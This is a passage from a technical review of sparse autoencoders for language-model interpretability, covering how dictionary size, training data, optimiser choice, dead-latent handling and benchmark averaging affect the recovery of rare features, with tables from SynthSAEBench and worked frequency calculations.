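The shape of the curve is also evidence against rare features being the only cause. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, under a power law without a constant, the error would fall by the same factor with each tenfold increase in latents, but the measured reductions get smaller. Larger SAEs could still produce this pattern if they used a smaller share of their latents for new features because of dead latents, too little data or manifolds. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, though few SAEs were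 available there.

The decomposition is therefore good evidence that missing features do not cause all of the remaining error, but it does not limit how many features are missing. If ten atoms of equal strength are active per token, the table's 3.3 percent for absent features at a million latents is about one missing atom every three tokens. 33 million missing features could produce that rate if each occurred once in 100 million tokens.

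### Choosing a size for a target frequency

Suppose someone wants to find a feature of typical strength that occurs once in a million tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE needs about a million latents in use to have an even chance of finding it. The feature has rank 530,000 in the example dictionary, so an ideal SAE would need about 530,000 latents. An even chance is low when the goal is to find one particular feature, so 4 million latents in use would be a reasonable choice. This means training 4.3 million latents if 7 percent of them die, as in the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, or 6.2 million if 35 percent die.

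The data requirement is separate. In the oracle calculation with ten equally strong atoms, reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes 39 occurrences, or 39 million tokens. Real SAEs probably need more, so the table also includes a more cautious figure of 1,000 occurrences. This is a planning assumption, and no theorem guarantees that it is enough. The last column uses the 1,000-occurrence figure and the fact that training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens.

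| Target frequency | Latents in use for an even chance | Tokens for 39 occurrences | Tokens for 1,000 occurrences | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.9 million | 100 million | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 39 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 390 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 39 billion | 1 trillion | 100 million |

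A feature that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many latents and ten times as many tokens, so it takes a hundred times as much compute. Weak features also take more compute. A feature with a coefficient half the usual size adds a quarter as much to the loss, so under a power law with an exponent of 1 it needs four times as many latents. It also needs four times as many occurrences, because the background is four times as strong by comparison. If manifolds absorb latents as they do with a = 0.5 and β = 0.05, finding ten times as many features takes about 27 times as many latents.

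Choosing the dictionary size that minimises the loss for a given compute budget can leave too little data to learn rare features. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss-minimising number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the number of training steps did. As the budget grows, the rarest features that have a latent would then occur fewer times during training. Someone looking for a rare feature should therefore first set the number of training tokens based on the feature's frequency, then use the remaining compute for latents.

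## Training for rare features and testing whether they were recovered

An SAE can in principle learn a rare feature if it has enough latents and training tokens. Whether it does depends on how much the training method learns from each occurrence, and ordinary gradient descent learns very little.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare atoms

Suppose that one latent represents atom φ and that its decoder direction is currently w. Assume that the atom always has coefficient 1, that the encoder detects it perfectly, and that the other latents explain the rest of every sample. On a sample that contains the atom, half the squared error is ½‖w − φ‖², which has the gradient w − φ. On all other samples the gradient is zero. The average gradient is therefore

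π·(w − φ),

where π is the atom's frequency. A step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηπ, so t steps shrink it by a factor of about e^(-ηπt). Shrinking it tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηπ) steps.

A larger step size η would speed up recovery of the rare atoms, but all atoms share the same η, and above about 2/π_max the error for the most common atom grows. With frequencies c·i^(-α), the rarest atom therefore takes K^α times as long as the most common one. In the example dictionary with η = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes about 4 steps for the most common atom, 2.3 million for the one-in-a-million atom and 440 million for the rarest. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when atoms occur together, the slowest direction still takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest.

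By the same calculation, an atom occurs 2.3·B/η times during those steps, whatever its frequency, where B is the number of samples per step. For B = 4,096 and η = 1, that is about 9,400 occurrences. By then, a direction that started at right angles to its atom has a cosine of 0.99 with it. The oracle calculation with ten active atoms needed 443 occurrences to reach the same cosine. Gradient descent needs about 20 times as many because each occurrence contributes only 1/4,096 of a step. Smaller batches reduce the number of occurrences needed but make the steps noisier.

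### Dividing out the frequency

Since the gradient is proportional to π, dividing each atom's update by π would make all atoms learn at the same speed. Fisher preconditioning generalizes this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the model's predicted data distribution. Changing a rare atom barely affects that distribution, so the rare atom gets a larger step.

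Vafaii and colleagues apply this idea in BeFOND, a sparse coding method without an encoder. Let E be the matrix of average products of latent activations in a batch, with the latents' frequencies on its diagonal, and let E_p be the same matrix as predicted by the model's prior over how often each latent is active. The ordinary gradient is the dictionary's error times E. Fisher preconditioning multiplies this by the inverse of E_p. If E_p equals E, the two cancel, and the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction.

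The theorem holds the activations fixed while the dictionary changes. In real training, the activations depend on the dictionary, and a latent that points in the wrong direction may not activate on its atom's samples. The theorem also requires E and E_p to match. If they differ by at most a fraction ε, the learning speed falls by at most that fraction, but for very rare atoms the mismatch within a batch is very large. With batches of 2,048 samples, the one-in-a-million atom is absent from 99.8 percent of batches. When it occurs, its frequency in the batch is about 490 times the correct prior. At a learning rate of 0.006, one of those used in the experiments, a single occurrence would then move the latent about 95 percent of the way to the best fit for that sample, if nothing else limited the step.

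Most SAEs use the Adam optimiser, which corrects part of the imbalance by dividing each update by the square root of the recent average squared gradient. For a rare atom, this average is proportional to π, so the update still has a factor of √π after the division. Vafaii and colleagues show that with known activations and the divisor frozen at its expected value, the ratio between the fastest and slowest directions is still at least K^(α/2). For the example dictionary, that is 10,000 instead of 100 million. In practice, Adam averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so the frozen divisor is a poor model for atoms that can be absent for longer.

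Learning all atoms at equal speed does not add occurrences of the rare ones, so a faster optimiser can at best bring training closer to the limit imposed by the data. In 50 million tokens, the one-in-a-million atom occurs about 50 times, and by the oracle calculation even a perfect averaging method would reach a cosine of only about 0.92. An atom that occurs twice would reach 0.43. If an atom never occurs, its entries in E are zero, and the theorem no longer applies because it requires E to be invertible.

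### A benchmark in which data are not scarce

SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, makes it possible to distinguish slow learning from a lack of data. It has 16,384 known atoms in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. The atoms' frequencies fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a Zipf-type curve with an exponent of 0.5. A pure power law with that exponent would end near 0.003, so the tail is somewhat steeper than the exponent suggests.

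The atoms do not activate independently. Of these atoms, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. A weaker pattern of correlations covers the whole dictionary.

With the recommended 200 million training samples, even the rarest atom occurs about 100,000 times. By the oracle calculation with 34 equally strong atoms, about 1,600 occurrences are enough for a cosine of 0.99, so a shortage of data does not explain a method's failure to recover an atom in this benchmark. The benchmark's tail is also very mild, since its rarest atom, with a frequency of 0.0005, would rank about 1,050th in the example dictionary, among the most common 0.001 percent.

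Vafaii and colleagues gave every method 16,384 latents, one per atom, and about 200 million samples. They paired latents with atoms one to one and computed each atom's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the atom's occurrences that the latent detects. The table gives averages over three random seeds, except for the modified versions, which had only one seed.

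| Method | Mean cosine with matched atom | F1, all atoms | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
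| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

BeFOND has the best score in every column, and its score on the rarest quarter is almost as high as its overall score. But the modified versions show that much of the failure on rare atoms had causes other than the lack of Fisher preconditioning. These versions combine measures against dead latents with a decaying learning rate and a different number of active latents. Even without Fisher preconditioning, Matryoshka's F1 on the rarest quarter more than doubled, and matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, reached 0.82.

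An ablation gives more direct evidence for the preconditioning. With natural gradients for both the activations and the dictionary, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. Two variants that used ordinary gradients for the dictionary were still below that after 100,000 updates. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each variant separately, so the variants differ in more than the type of gradient. The mean-field method also infers activations iteratively and trains its dictionary with Adam. Its F1 on the rarest quarter was 0.73, against BeFOND's 0.95. Adam's remaining factor for this benchmark is the square root of 800, or about 28, which could explain part of the gap, but the methods' settings also differ.

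Better detection of active atoms also helps. In BeFOND, latents with similar directions suppress one another, so once one latent has explained part of a sample, its neighbours become less active. In a harder version of the benchmark with 256 dimensions and 4,096 latents, suppression raised the mean cosine from 0.28 to 0.69. Suppression matters more for rare atoms than for common ones, because false activations caused by common neighbours can easily outnumber a rare atom's own occurrences.

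BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. With 524,288 latents on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, BeFOND took 989 seconds per million tokens and BatchTopK took 70. At those speeds, training on 50 million tokens would take almost 14 hours with BeFOND and about one hour with BatchTopK. In the same time, BatchTopK could train on about 14 times as many tokens. In a Zipfian dictionary, about 14 times as many atoms would then reach the required number of occurrences. BeFOND is the better choice when text is scarce. If a feature has occurred only a few times, training on more text would probably help more than using BeFOND.

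Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B, but the model's true atoms are unknown, so these results do not measure atom recovery. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND's best single latent classified texts with an average accuracy of 78.9 percent across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4 percent for Matryoshka. On a test of whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others, BeFOND scored 0.83 and BatchTopK 0.75. Neither test sorts concepts by frequency, so a method could improve on both without learning any more rare features.

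### Raising the frequency in the training data

Training on selected text makes a rare feature more frequent in the training data. Suppose a feature occurs once in a million tokens of general text, and nearly all its occurrences are in chemistry texts, which make up 0.1 percent of the corpus. In a dataset of only chemistry texts, it occurs about once in a thousand tokens, so collecting a thousand occurrences takes about a million tokens instead of a billion. The feature also contributes about a thousand times as much to the average loss, so a much smaller dictionary may include it.

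Muhamed and colleagues developed specialised SAEs of this kind in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). According to the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, specialised sampling and a tilted risk improve access to rare concepts. Tilted risk replaces the average loss with

(1/t)·log(average of e^(t·loss)),

which gives more weight to samples with high loss. If a missing atom adds 1 to the loss on its samples, they get e^t times the weight of otherwise equal samples, or about 148 times for t = 5. The formula cannot tell why a sample has a high loss, however, so it also gives more weight to noisy samples and to samples with unusually many active atoms.

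*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE latent for a raised hemidiaphragm, which illustrates how specific latents in a specialised domain can be. The latent was active on 159 of 500,000 tokens, or about one in 3,000, and its description predicted its activations with an F1 of 0.97. A raised hemidiaphragm would come up far less often in general text. The F1 score measures how well the description fits the latent, not whether the latent's direction is correct.

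Selecting data requires knowing in advance where the rare feature occurs, and it makes features from other domains rarer or removes them. The SAE can also fail to learn a latent for a chemistry feature that is active on nearly every token, because the feature becomes part of the dataset's mean and a constant offset can reproduce it. Frequencies measured in the selected text have to be multiplied by the domain's share of general text, here 0.1 percent, to get the frequencies in ordinary use.

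Some training rules instead favor more common features over rare ones. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) restrict each batch to a pool of latents with high total activation, so that rare, strong activations don't crowd out features of middling frequency. On Pythia-160M, their SAEs did better than BatchTopK at classifying texts with a few latents. A method designed to exclude some rare features can thus improve a standard benchmark score.

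### Keeping latents alive

A dead latent gets no gradient, so it cannot learn any atom, rare or common. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trained SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, this loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. For standard SAEs on Qwen3-8B, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found that 61 to 83 percent of latents were dead without the loss, depending on the layer, and almost none were dead with it.

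Many latents die for reasons unrelated to rare features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces many deaths to the mean of the activation vectors. Let γ be the length of the mean divided by the typical size of the variation around it. If γ is large, a latent that points away from the mean starts with a strongly negative input, and no sample can activate it. Over 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that never activate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −4.26/γ. This is about 0.001 percent for γ = 1 and 39 percent for γ = 15, the approximate value for the protein model AlphaFold3.

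In a TopK SAE, a second group of latents dies because latents that point towards the mean are always selected ahead of them. The auxiliary loss speeds up recovery for this group but not for latents whose inputs are always negative. Subtracting the mean before training adds almost no computation and reduced the initial share of dead latents for AlphaFold3 from 98 percent to under 5 percent. The problem was worst in protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without dead latents for every language model in the study.

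Coherent atoms can also lead to dead latents. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active per sample. With unrelated atoms, few latents died. When all atoms shared a component that gave them pairwise cosines of about 0.9, 97.7 percent of the latents in a TopK SAE died. Sparsity and noise were the same in both cases, so rarity cannot explain the difference.

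However, the shared component may have had its effect through the mean. If all coefficients equal 1 and the data are not centred, 16 atoms that share a component produce a mean about 12 times as large as the variation around it. At that ratio, Simon and colleagues' formula for TopK SAEs predicts that about 96 percent of latents are dead before training begins, close to the observed share. Repeating the experiment with centred data would show how much of the effect comes from coherence itself.

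As a remedy, Chaudhry and colleagues add a penalty on squared activations and give each latent its own sparsity penalty. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 128 active per token, this lowered the share of dead latents from 80 to 39 percent, but it also lowered explained variance from 0.66 to 0.47. The TopK SAE baseline had no auxiliary loss, so the experiment does not show that adaptive penalties are better than standard practice. On Pythia-70M, with about 16 active latents, 6.6 percent of the new method's latents were dead, compared with 2.3 percent for TopK.

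The adaptive penalty could also remove latents that correctly represent rare features. It rises as a latent's average activation falls, up to ten times the base value. A latent that is correctly active once in a million tokens has a very low average, so it gets the maximum penalty, while a common latent can get as little as a hundredth of the base value. To survive, a latent has to reduce the rest of the loss by more than its penalty adds, which is harder when the penalty is high. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining dead latents reflect a lack of data, because training may be too short to activate very specialised features.

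Measures against dead latents can also damage correct rare latents, because both are almost always inactive. If training treats a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, a perfect latent for the rarest atom of the example dictionary has a 95 percent chance of meeting that criterion in any 10-million-token stretch. The auxiliary loss may then train it on whatever error is currently largest. The modified Matryoshka recipe replaces latents that have been inactive for 100 updates, or about 100,000 samples. This is safe in SynthSAEBench, where the rarest atom occurs about 50 times in that period, but a perfect latent for the one-in-a-million atom would have about a 90 percent chance of being replaced in any such period.

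The modified BatchTopK recipe keeps each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch of 1,024 samples. An atom that appears in one in a million samples would be absent from 99.9 percent of batches, and in those batches the activation kept for its latent would be false. The recipe turns this rule off for the last tenth of training, but by then the latent may have drifted far from its atom.

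For rare features, the inactivity threshold should be several times longer than the average gap between occurrences. If the threshold is five times the average gap, a correct latent would stay inactive throughout less than 1 percent of periods of that length. For a feature that occurs once per million tokens, this means a threshold of at least 5 million tokens.

Having few dead latents does not imply good recovery either. The ReLU SAE in the table has fewer dead latents than the modified BatchTopK SAE (149 against 504) but a lower F1 on the rarest quarter. A revived latent may become a copy of a common atom or a mixture of several. Group Bias Adaptation, which assigns target frequencies to groups of latents, keeps latents active without guaranteeing that they match rare atoms.

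### Planting features of known frequency

Measuring recovery in a language model requires some features whose directions are known. A practical way to get them is to plant them before training the SAE, by choosing random unit vectors and adding each one to the activation vectors of randomly chosen tokens. With 500 million training tokens, one could plant 50 directions at each of five frequencies, from one in a thousand tokens to one in 10 million, so each direction would occur between 50 and 500,000 times. Each should be about as strong as a typical feature, because a stronger one needs fewer occurrences to be recovered.

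After training, each planted direction is paired with a different latent and counts as recovered if their cosine exceeds 0.8. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because among a million random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given planted direction has a cosine of only about 0.1.

Random directions planted at random tokens are easier to recover than most natural features, which tend to occur with related features. A harder version of the test plants a direction only on tokens where a particular common latent is active, and gives it a cosine of 0.5 with that latent's direction. An SAE that fails the easy version at some frequency is unlikely to recover natural features of equal strength at that frequency, and one that passes only the easy version may still miss them.

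Labelled natural features avoid this problem, but their true directions are unknown, so one can only test whether some latent is active on the right tokens. The training penalty in *C²R* (2026) acts more weakly on latents that are rarely active in a batch, so the paper tested whether more specific latents absorbed 26 features for letters of the alphabet in Gemma-2-2B. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. This is a useful comparison of features with different frequencies, but letters cover too narrow a range of frequencies to represent features that occur once in a million tokens.

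A test of recovery should vary a feature's strength separately from its frequency. Oozeer and colleagues designed such a test, with four groups of artificial atoms that combine low or high frequency with low or high strength. They had not yet measured recovery, because their new SAEs were unstable during training. Their design would also make recovery hard in every group, because with 1,024 atoms and frequencies of 0.02 and 0.20, about 113 atoms are active at once in only 256 dimensions.

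### Repeating the test and checking precision

Estimating recovery rates reliably requires enough features in each frequency band. With 50 planted directions in a band, a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If none of the 50 is recovered, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Reporting how often the features actually occurred also helps, since a feature expected to occur 50 times typically occurs between 36 and 64 times.

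The initial weights and the sample of text can both change the result, so the test should vary them separately. In Vafaii and colleagues' experiments, the original Matryoshka SAE had an F1 of 0.41 on the rarest quarter of features, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.09 over three seeds, while the interval for BeFOND was less than ±0.01. Varying only the seed would miss variation from the data, which is largest for features with few occurrences. These repetitions are needed even when the loss is smaller, because in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction stabilized long before the learned directions became reproducible.

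A latent may point in the right direction and still detect its feature poorly. Among the modified SAEs, JumpReLU had a higher mean cosine than Matryoshka (0.86 against 0.84) but a lower F1 on the rarest quarter (0.73 against 0.85). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision. Even on the 4,096 most common atoms of their benchmark, the best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97.

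Precision is the harder condition for rare features. A latent might detect 90 percent of the occurrences of a feature that occurs on one in a million tokens, and be falsely active on one in 100,000 other tokens. In a million tokens, it would have on average 0.9 correct activations and 10 false ones, so its precision would be about 8 percent. Its accuracy would be 99.999 percent, because it is correctly inactive on almost every token. In a test set where half the tokens contain the feature, the same latent would have a precision of almost 100 percent.

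Finding 100 natural occurrences of such a feature takes about 100 million test tokens. A method that needs fewer tokens is to measure recall on tokens that contain the feature, measure the false-activation rate on ordinary text, and combine the two using the feature's true frequency. The ordinary text still has to be long enough to measure a very small rate. In 10 million tokens, the latent above would have about 100 false activations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percent.

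### How averages hide the tail

The choice of what to average over can hide rare features completely. SynthSAEBench's F1 score averages over latents, comparing each one with the atom it resembles most, so an atom that no latent resembles does not enter the average. Vafaii and colleagues average over atoms instead, but even this can hide poor recovery of the rarest ones. The modified JumpReLU SAE has an F1 of 0.85 over all atoms, which combines about 0.89 for the more common three quarters with 0.73 for the rarest quarter.

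The effect is much larger with a longer tail. Suppose someone uses 1,000 labelled features to test an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Common features are easier to find and label, so they make up most of the test set. In the table below, the numbers of labelled and recovered features are invented, and the last column gives the number of atoms the example dictionary has in each band.

| Frequency | Occurrences in training | Labelled features | Recovered | Atoms in the example dictionary |
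|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Over 500,000 | 500 | 490 (98%) | 530 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 to 500,000 | 400 | 360 (90%) | 52,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | 50 to 5,000 | 90 | 18 (20%) | 5.2 million |
| Below 1 in 10 million | Under 50 | 10 | 0 (0%) | 95 million |

The SAE recovers 868 of the 1,000 labelled features, or 87 percent. If the same rates held in each band of the example dictionary, the recovered atoms would account for about 62 percent of all activations but only 1.1 percent of the atoms. The three figures are all correct averages of the same four recovery rates, with different weights. The evidence is weakest for the lowest band, which contains 95 percent of the dictionary. None of its labelled features were recovered, but there were only ten, so the true rate could be as high as 26 percent.
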